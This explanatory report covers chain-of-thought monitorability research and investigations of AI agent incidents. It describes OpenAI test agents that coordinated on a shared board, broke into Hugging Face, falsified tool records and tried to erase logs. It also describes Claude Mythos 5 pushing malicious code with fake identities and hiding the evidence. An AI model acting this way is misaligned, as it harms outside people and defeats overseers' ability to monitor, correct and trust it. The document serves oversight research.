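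*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where the hint affected its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 per cent. Chen and colleagues also studied models trained with rewards for exploiting hints. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The kind of model and its training predicted the rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on how researchers decide whether a text acknowledges a hint. Three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

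These rates determine how much an investigator can infer from silence. Suppose there is initially a 50 per cent chance that a hint drove the answer, and the chain of thought doesn't mention it. If *d* is the disclosure rate, and models never mention hints that had no effect, the chance falls to

(1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*)

| Case | Disclosure rate | Chance that the hint drove the answer, after silence |
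|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 43% |
| Models trained to exploit hints | 2% | 49% |

When the most open model doesn't mention a hint, that is substantial evidence that the hint had no effect, but the same omission is almost no evidence for models trained to exploit hints. The same reasoning would apply to a memory item that an agent retrieved but didn't mention, although rates measured on exam questions may not carry over to an agent at work.

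A model that leaves an influence out of its stated reasons isn't necessarily hiding it either. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A model hiding misconduct would probably do the reverse.

A companion paper, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), compares the chain of thought with the answer the user sees. Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the hinted wrong answer.

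| Chain of thought | Visible answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint | Mentions it | 32.4% |
| Mentions the hint | Omits it | 55.4% |
| Omits the hint | Mentions it | 0.5% |
| Omits the hint | Omits it | 11.8% |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used hint-related words in 93 per cent of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 visible answers. Young suspects training caused the difference, because rewards for correct answers do not encourage a model to explain the hint to the user.

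The word search is crude because it counts "source" or "pattern" as a mention even if the model was discussing something else, and it misses paraphrases. Some models may also have chosen the wrong answer without help from the hint, so they had no influence to disclose. But the gap between the chain of thought and the visible answer is large enough to matter for log design. An intent field, like the visible answer, is written for a reader, so it may leave out influences that the chain of thought would have shown.

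### Tasks too hard to do without writing

A model can follow a professor's hint without writing anything about it, because doing so takes no calculation. When a task is too hard to do in one go, the model has to write out intermediate steps and work from them. If a harmful plan requires that much reasoning, some of the plan should appear in the text. This is the best argument for trusting a chain of thought, even one that leaves out many small influences.

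OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. The paper behind that announcement, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad runs it catches by the share of good runs it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent and clears 80 per cent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no good runs. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote in their chains of thought.

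Both findings hold less well for the newest models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) concludes that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are fading. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are fading faster than the institute expected.

One of those properties is a model's need to write out its working. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's limit on a broader set of tasks is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier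 predicted, from models released up to April 2026, that the limit might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

Models have also become better at leaving out particular content when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so its result doesn't show how often models do this unprompted. In September, The Stack reported that OpenAI's own documentation for Astra describes shorter chains of thought that often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), reports that better base models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write. Both are imperfect measures of monitorability, but the team expects monitorability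 to decline further as models improve.

A model may also write its reasoning differently when it expects someone to read it. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one test that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents wrote markedly less reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching. Even a full explanation can be unsound. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for believing that its targets were simulated.

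Without the chain of thought, investigators would have to rely on records of actions, which can also be inadequate. The institute asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards refused in 64 per cent of runs. Of its attempts, 45 per cent succeeded without raising an alarm, or about 16 in every 100 runs. For earlier models, less than 15 per cent of attempts succeeded undetected. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

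An agent's reasoning can also remain transparent when the agent tries to interfere with other records. OpenAI reported that this happened when Astra agents tried to alter their own run records and weaken the monitoring of internal work. METR, an independent research group, found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. That may well include a scheme that an agent pursues over many sessions. Investigators of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident drew on reasoning text to infer motives. Deleting an error note, however, takes one command and little planning. If the shop's agent wrote just before line 6 that it wanted to hide the failed import, that would be strong evidence of concealment. If it wrote nothing about the import, an investigator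 would learn very little and would need reruns or perhaps tools that read a model's internal activity.

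## The shared message board in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had coordinated through notes they left for one another. Outside investigators later received the notes and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, so they could compare the notes with what individual agents had read, thought and done.

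In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did from 7 to 13 July. Two of the investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

### How the agents came to share notes

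The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes. Many had an impossible task because the specified weakness gave no way to reach the flag. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks.

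The sandboxes shared an internal store of software packages called Artifactory. One agent, later known as PHASEONE10841 after its task, found that it could create directories in the store's cache. By the evening of 8 July, about seven hours later, it had concluded that its task was impossible. It realised that other agents might see the directories' names, and it created a directory with a request for ideas as its name. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting in the same place, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

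The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check. The investigators think that most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack was about how to get past the check the agents expected.

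On 10 July an agent posted Hugging Face credentials it had found exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it got Hugging Face's servers to return private data, and hundreds of agents stopped other work to join. About 700 took part. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's staff had already found an earlier board. Agents had been leaving notes in Artifactory since May, and on 27 June responders traced suspicious traffic to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to pass messages. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI reports that its incident-response leaders did not know at the time how significant these messages were. After an outage, the company switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July, which erased the old board,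 and the tests resumed the next day.

### The board as external memory

The board worked like other agent memory, except that all the agents shared it. OpenAI found that similar channels had developed from private notes during training. An agent would write something into shared infrastructure, often as external memory or to test a system, and another agent would find it and infer that there were other agents.

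The clearest use of the board as memory was a handover between two agents. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent announced that it had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the new agent could take over its research, and posted an encoded file of its findings and current projects. After reading the file, the successor noted that it did not need to inspect one piece of source code because PHASEONE10841 had already done so. The successor later handed out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those sent on the board while it was active.

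Messages on the board also survived when an agent lost part of its memory. From time to time, an agent's container, the isolated environment in which it ran, reset to an earlier state. The reset returned the agent's context to that state too and erased the recent part of its transcript. Some agents apparently began to post backups of their notes on the board for this reason. After a reset, one agent found messages under its own name. It reasoned that it had written them but did not remember sending them.

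That agent shows why having written a message is weak evidence that an agent later knew what it said. A person who wrote a warning usually knows what it says, but after a reset an agent knows only what it has read since. To show that the agent had certain information, an investigator must therefore find when it read the message again.

Even an agent that used the board regularly would have seen only part of it. The list of top-level entries had grown to 14 megabytes by the evening of 9 July, and agents began creating inbox directories so replies would not get lost. A warning could therefore sit on the board for days without reaching most of the agents using it.

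On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the cache. They used these to regain administrator access to Artifactory, according to OpenAI. An investigator who looked only at that run would have found no record of where the material came from.

### What the messages could not show alone

The stored messages were unusually informative for a memory log because the investigators had their full text. The messages included questions, offers of help, assignments and reports of results. After their second visit to OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had sorted the messages into basic types and traced how the agents' conventions developed. They still could not tell how sophisticated the coordination was, and at that point they had only a minority of the relevant transcripts.

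| What the board held | What the transcripts added |
|---|---|
| A message signed with a name | Which agent wrote it, and that a name usually meant the same agent each time |
| The word "PHASEONE" in many messages | That it was an agent's name, and not a phase of a project as the investigators had thought |
| An assignment | Whether an agent read it and took it on |
| An automatic alert that something had opened a flag file | In some cases, that the agent had set off its own alarm |
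| A request to other agents for permission | Why the agent asked, and what it did after the answer |

The last row comes from an agent that had gained access to someone's email credentials. It considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this might be social engineering and asked on the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the idea. The first agent noted the veto in its reasoning and concluded that it should not send the email. The veto probably changed what the agent did, because the transcripts show that it had been undecided until then, which can't be seen from the question and answer on the board.

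In another exchange, agents pressed another agent to run an experiment that would almost certainly ruin its chance of passing. One argued in a message that the agent had little to lose, since it had already seen its flag, and that the result could save hundreds of others. In its reasoning, the agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness to the group and decided to go ahead. The investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment, so they had evidence of the pressure and the decision but not of the act.

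To estimate influence across the whole board, the investigators had an AI model pick out important messages and score, from 1 to 5, how much an agent changed what it was doing each time it read one. This is weaker evidence than rerunning the agents without a message, because an agent may change course for some other reason just after reading it. The investigators could not do a rerun because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

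The timing suggests that the board influenced many agents. Before one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, about 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. Within hours of that confirmation, more than 90 per cent were. Hundreds of separate agents would be unlikely to change their plans in the same way on the same morning without a common source. But the timing doesn't show how much of the change came from the news itself, from seeing others join, or from receiving an order.

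### Tracing messages to their writers

Any agent could post under any name, so the name on a message did not prove who had written it. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day at least 19 had published keys and signed 429 messages. Signatures could show that two messages came from the same key holder, but not which run held the key. At least one agent accepted a signed message without checking the signature.

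Wijk and colleagues therefore drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the point where an agent had written each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For another six, it found an agent that had probably written the message or a script that posted it, but not the action itself. In most of those cases, the transcript broke off too early or a reset had wiped the relevant part. The search found no author for the remaining message.

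Finding 99 of the 100 sampled writers suggests that the transcripts covered nearly all the agents that posted, though the true share could be as low as about 95 per cent. The transcripts covered less of the agents' activity, which the investigators put at a little over 90 per cent, because a known agent's transcript could still have gaps.

The same method had earlier exposed a serious gap in the transcripts. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285, found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. The investigators' first sample of 100 messages included 15 about the attack, but the investigators could find the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then did the same with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25 per cent of them. Allowing for missed matches, the transcripts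 held roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

| | First set | Final set |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 285 | About 1,300 |
| How OpenAI chose them | Signs of the intrusion | The first set, plus ExploitGym runs that mentioned the board's location |
| Share of activity covered | Roughly 30% | A little over 90% |

The first search, which started from the harm, missed most of the agents involved. Nearly all of them turned up in a later search that started from the shared memory. An operator investigating a group of agents should probably start there too, since an agent can contribute to an attack by posting a tool or an assignment without touching the victim's systems.

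The investigators also needed times to establish that an agent read a message before it acted, but the transcripts gave them only for the start and end of each run. They estimated the rest from moments when an agent saw the current time, for example in a web server's reply. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them. The typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the predictions were within five minutes of the true time, but the worst was about nine hours off. The errors were largest where an agent had seen the time only rarely, so the order of two events a minute apart is often uncertain.

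### Why the agents attacked

The obvious explanation is that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Hugging Face hosts datasets for cybersecurity tests, and the agents downloaded private ones. OpenAI describes the behaviour as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online.

The transcripts suggest a different main motive. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, about 8 to 9 am UTC on 11 July, and tag every reason each of the 100 gave, so one agent could receive several tags.

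| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs, from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
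| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the top two tags, so the counts alone barely distinguish the two motives. The analysts also chose a primary motive for each agent. For about 60 per cent it was understanding the scorer, and for about 30 per cent it was finding solutions or other agents' records. This division is also uncertain, because an agent might want another run's records to see how that run was scored. The investigators did not have time to check the tags in detail.

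The order of events is better evidence against simple theft. More than a day before the attack began, the agents could already calculate any flag, and they attacked anyway. This resembles Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of purpose, with the flag as the guaranteed outcome. An agent that already had its flag cannot have attacked to get it. It might still have attacked to find a worked solution to copy, but many agents were already confident that no legitimate solution to their task existed.

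The agents thought they lacked a way to make a flag look honestly earned. An investigator can't recognise this purpose without knowing that the agents mistakenly believed the scorer was strict. Someone who knew only how OpenAI had actually set up the test would see agents with the right answers breaking into another company for no apparent reason, and might conclude that they wanted to do harm.

The two explanations also suggest different precautions. If the agents were looking for answers, OpenAI could have reduced the risk by keeping answer keys off the internet, but that would have done little to stop agents that already had the flags.

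Individual agents had their own motives, some of them vague. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped that other agents' logs might contain something new, and reasoned that it had enough budget to "help broader ecosystem". The successor to PHASEONE10841 hoped that Hugging Face's network might be connected to the programs the agent had to break into. It sent agents to look for a connection and seemed to lose interest when they found none, which is what one would expect if the connection was its purpose. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget instead.

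All of this relies on reasoning text, which can leave out real influences. Only 25 of the 100 agents were tagged for an assignment or a division of labour, and only 21 for helping others, yet almost the entire board changed direction within hours. The agents may have responded mainly to the news that the attack worked, or the presence of other agents may have affected them more than their reasoning showed.

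### Knowing it was out of bounds

The agents often recognised that nobody had authorised the attack. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that the agents knew their behaviour was unintended, and no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

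A few agents held back. One identified the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another found a key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to do so, although it continued to use stolen credentials. Such concerns rarely had much effect, but they rule out ignorance as an explanation for the behavior of the agents that expressed them, which a list of board messages could not have done.

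The investigators also searched all the transcripts for agents that considered telling a human. The search returned ten cases, of which only three to six were genuine, and no agent in these cases tried to alert a human. According to the AI analyst that read them, some agents thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. Some posted about the problem on the message board instead. One of these found a private key in a log and asked the other agents to contain the leak urgently.

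The investigators found little reasoning about hiding from humans, although the agents' silence towards humans might suggest that they were doing so. The clearest examples were aimed at Hugging Face, such as a malicious code change with a harmless description. Agents discussed deceiving the automated scorer far more often and quite openly. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary with the same title as the full report, Greenblatt (2026) likewise says that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

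The investigation did not cover whether the agents had a standing goal, but OpenAI has provided some evidence. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, and agents with more room to reason were more likely to join in. The behaviour therefore depended heavily on the agents being stuck, which is hard to reconcile with a general wish to attack other companies. In preliminary results from a new test that OpenAI built after the incident, attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure could fall to less than 1 per cent of the baseline when models ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's coding product.

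But the behaviour began before July. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal model and found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data between agents, had risen sharply during the run. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improper means to get around a blocked task. This suggests that agents learned a habit of doing this when the permitted route fails, and they could carry that habit into other jobs.

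### Falsified and missing records

The agents' interest in deceiving the scorer made some of the transcripts unreliable. At least 96 of them, or about 7 per cent, contained tool records that an agent had deliberately falsified. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments like this one, and no agent that had used the technique to hide an important action. However, they acknowledge that a more skilful falsification would be harder to detect. Their search also missed some known cases, including one by PHASEONE10841.

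Because the agents could falsify tool records, the transcript was no longer a reliable record of what an agent had done to the outside world. To check that, an investigator would need a second record, made where the agent could not reach it, such as Hugging Face's own server logs. The transcript was still a good record of what information an agent had, because the agents could not use the technique to receive text without it appearing in the transcript.

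OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, but the investigators found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. The two reports can both be right if the graders and monitors read a different record from those transcripts; otherwise, OpenAI's statement is wrong.

Many agents also wanted to erase records of earlier events, especially of when they first saw their flag. They edited log files they could reach, though they usually understood that these were not the real transcripts. The investigators saw no successful edits to earlier entries in the transcripts they had.

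More of the record was missing by accident. Resets destroyed the records of an estimated 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after finding the board, and some transcripts stopped early for unknown reasons. Around 01:30 on 12 July many agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that an AI analyst had identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that something external ended the runs. These agents probably never submitted an answer, so nobody can see what they would have done with the information they were looking for.

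The board was also incomplete. Agents exchanged messages in other parts of Artifactory and on outside services, though the investigators believe these were a small share of the messages. Some agents tried to delete or edit messages on the main board, apparently without success. But agents had administrator access to the machines running the store by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. The investigators think a significant change is unlikely but can't rule it out. A hash chain with codes stored elsewhere would have revealed any such change.

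### AI agents as the analysts

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often millions of tokens. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model used by the other 5 per cent or so of the agents in the attack.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several problems with the analysts' work. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool records, which were found only in follow-up work on the last visit. Together the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and obscured some of the most important findings.

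The analysts also tended to take the side of the agent they were reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless description, the analyst did not plainly call this deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. The analysts were reading about copies of their own model secretly cooperating with other agents. The investigators found no sign that any analyst had lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if one had.

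Albergotti (2026), Semafor's technology editor, argued in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* that the investigation had tested using AI to counter rogue AI, and that it had not worked well enough. The results are more mixed. The analysts did well when a person could easily check the answer, such as when they matched a message to the action that wrote it. Their judgements about motive and deception were much harder to check, and those are the findings a sympathetic reader would distort. The small number of agents found deceiving humans may therefore be too low. The investigators believe that careful people with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that no such team could have covered the material in the time available.

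### Who set the terms

OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. These limits excluded most of the boards' earlier history and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

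The questions were also limited. METR had recently called for independent inquiries into why AI agents misbehave. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR thought a proper inquiry should establish which models were involved, what conditions they acted under and which safeguards were active. The agreement with OpenAI covered the models and their instructions, but excluded how well the safeguards had worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

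OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise in the report. They took no payment apart from the credits.

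Critics responded that three people could not adequately investigate an incident of this size in six days, and that an inquiry should not depend on a model that had taken part in the attack. Some objected to the word "independent" because OpenAI could cut the text and could decline to invite the same people back after the next incident, which gave the three a reason to soften their criticism. One critic wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the NTSB has after an air crash.

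The investigators had partly conceded this in their report. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew they might discourage AI companies from calling in outsiders, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions. They also point out that OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps they had identified, and supplied the larger set of transcripts after they showed that the first was incomplete.

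The report contains almost nothing about standing goals, and this is where the limits on time and questions matter most. They matter less for who wrote which message, because the investigators could measure how much they were missing. Even there, they had to be on OpenAI's premises to check details. In some footnotes, they explain that they added a story after leaving and could no longer confirm a detail.

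## Two inquiries into Claude Mythos 5's actions in a British test

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software developer during a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test in July 2026. Unlike the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it was still available for reruns afterward. Anthropic and AISI each published an inquiry on 23 October. Both found that Mythos 5 behaved worse than the other models they compared, but they disagree on why newer models behaved better.

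### The worst run

The agents had to retrieve a flag from a simulated company network. UK AISI deliberately gave them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs.

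The test had faults. Some instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs where it received such instructions. Cyber Daily reported that AISI had also not realised it needed to tell the models not to manipulate people.

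In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods. When they failed, it concluded that its target got software from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and searched for related projects. It chose one maintained by a real developer with no connection to the test. The agent evaded GitHub's sign-up checks, proposed a change containing malicious code, and used fake identities to press the developer to accept it.

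Another GitHub user publicly identified the malware. The agent then rewrote its code history to remove the evidence, called the malicious part an accident, and timed fake endorsements so that they would look independent, according to The Record. Nobody accepted the change, and the run ended when the agent reached its token limit. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reported that Anthropic called the agent's hiding of evidence "a severe form of dishonesty". This deception is strong evidence that the agent wanted its code accepted, but much weaker evidence that it expected to hurt a real person, because an agent that believed it was playing the attacker in an exercise would also hide evidence.

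### How the inquiries worked

AISI restarted the agent from a compacted version of its memory. Järviniemi and colleagues summarised the transcript at the point where the agent was about to submit its malicious code, using the same compaction process as the original test. The summary referred to real people as "personas". It also stated as fact that the developer was an AI agent, a doubtful inference from the project's instruction file for Anthropic's programming agent.

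The researchers corrected this wording and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the developer's account was older than the exercise and that an attack would affect real people. They then either let the agent continue for up to 50 turns, with another AI model making up the results of its commands, or asked it directly about the developer. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for a total of 225 runs per model.

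Anthropic examined the worst transcript in depth and looked at the other eight. XenoSpectrum reported that in six of these, Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed the password of the computer used for the evaluation, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI code reviewers.

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had examined a similar attack by the same model. According to its instructions, Mythos 5 had no internet access, but a faulty setup gave it some. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside computers installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic considers the GitHub attack about as serious as this one.

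| | AISI on the GitHub attack | Anthropic on the PyPI attack |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns | From an edited summary, for up to 50 turns | From chosen points in an edited transcript |
| Questions to the model | Whether the developer was real and in scope | Whether its actions could affect real systems |
| Internal activity | Not examined | Examined with two tools |
| Mythos 5 in a new simulated test | Tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs | Took a severely harmful action in about 80% |

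The two October inquiries were not fully separate, because Anthropic and AISI shared transcripts and discussed their findings. Each organisation also had a reason to favour certain conclusions, since Anthropic built the model and AISI designed the test.

### Whether it thought everything was simulated

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and part of its environment was simulated. In its reasoning in the PyPI transcript, it treated 72 per cent of the results it received as part of the simulation and did not address whether another 27 per cent were. In July, Anthropic took such statements at face value and reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In August, AISI was more cautious about the GitHub attack. According to the software company Hexnode, AISI had not determined when the agent understood that its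 actions were real.

If the model attacked because it believed the internet was not real, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. Anthropic tested this by adding evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to the PyPI upload. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model still acted outside its sandbox in about 45 per cent of runs.

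After about four of AISI's clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued in all 25 runs (AISI counted preparing an attack as continuing). AISI had removed the word "personas" from every version of the summary, so that word cannot have been necessary for the attack.

The model also gave poor reasons for thinking that the developer was not real. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument. In one, the model cited the match between the project's subject and the exercise's theme as evidence, although it had found the project by searching for that theme. Every invalid argument they observed favored the conclusion that the developer was simulated. If the model had merely been careless, some of its errors should have favored the opposite conclusion.

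One of Anthropic's experiments supports the view that the model sincerely believed the server was emulated. When the researchers added a line stating that the server was a live host on the public internet and not an emulation, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it. It isn't clear why one line worked when AISI's 16 clarifications had failed. The line's position may have mattered, because it came just before the model's next decision, while AISI's edits were spread through a long summary that still listed the next steps of the attack.

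### Whether it knew and went on

The gap between the model's answers and its actions suggests that it knew it might hurt someone. When Anthropic questioned it shortly after it committed to the PyPI upload, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88 per cent of its answers. In another experiment, it admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of answers when told that they were private, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. The difference is modest, but if the model's answers about the internet were sincere, they should not depend on who would read them.

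Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words. At 44 of the 234 steps where the model explicitly called its environment simulated, the translation indicated that the environment was real. Such tools can produce made-up descriptions, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak.

The model may also have thought about harm less while working than its answers suggest, because a question about harm prompts it to think about harm. In AISI's reruns, models explicitly considered harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. The results also depended on the question asked. Six of seven models often attacked despite answering that a real person would be harmed, but only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the question was simply whether the developer was real.

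AISI suggests that Mythos 5's alignment training, meant to make it respect limits and avoid harm, may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of reasoning dishonestly. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that Mythos 5 could recognise the harm, but they do not establish that it had the harm in mind each time it acted.

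### Persistence at the task

Another possibility is that Mythos 5 continued mainly because it was already trying to complete the task. Anthropic tested this by inserting a user message that limited the scope to the systems named in the task, and varying how many turns the model took between reading this message and making the decision being tested.

| Turns after the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
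|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder became less effective within three turns of the model's own activity, so finding it in a transcript would prove that the model had access to it but not that it influenced what the model did.

An explicit ban also worked much better than facts about the developer. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK to the summary with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs instead of all 25. With so few runs, the true rate of continuing could be from about 4 to 30 per cent.

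As the attack continued, the model also became surer that the developer was simulated. When the researchers questioned it after every turn in the 25 runs with all the clarifications, it said so more and more often. But a different AI model judged that the incoming results were evidence against a link to the exercise in 18 of those runs and evidence for a link in only one.

In the PyPI run, the model's admissions of possible harm fell almost to zero as it worked, then jumped to about 40 per cent after a second compaction. One explanation is that the model's own earlier reasoning had kept it convinced, and compaction removed much of that text.

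Persistence better explains why the model continued the attack than why it began. Anthropic acknowledges that reruns starting in the middle of an attack may exaggerate the problem, because the transcript already contains harmful actions. This objection applies less to AISI's broader test, in which each of 100 scenarios began with a summary of failed attempts to solve a hacking challenge. Mythos 5 still tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. When it did not, it usually gave a practical barrier as the reason, such as being unable to open an account.

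AISI's inquiry and Anthropic's September assessment both conclude that the model's drive to finish the task distorted its reasoning, which AISI calls "motivated reasoning". They therefore treat persistence and the false belief as compatible explanations. This account fits the evidence better than a simple mistake or a wish to harm the developer. AISI's 100 scenarios also suggest that motivated reasoning was a lasting tendency in the model, which no single transcript could have established.

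The two inquiries differ on where the tendency came from. AISI suspects that training favoured models that reach convenient conclusions, but says its evidence is indirect because it lacks details of the training. Anthropic found biased reasoning in training records, but this reasoning did not become more common as training went on, and the company could not identify a root cause.

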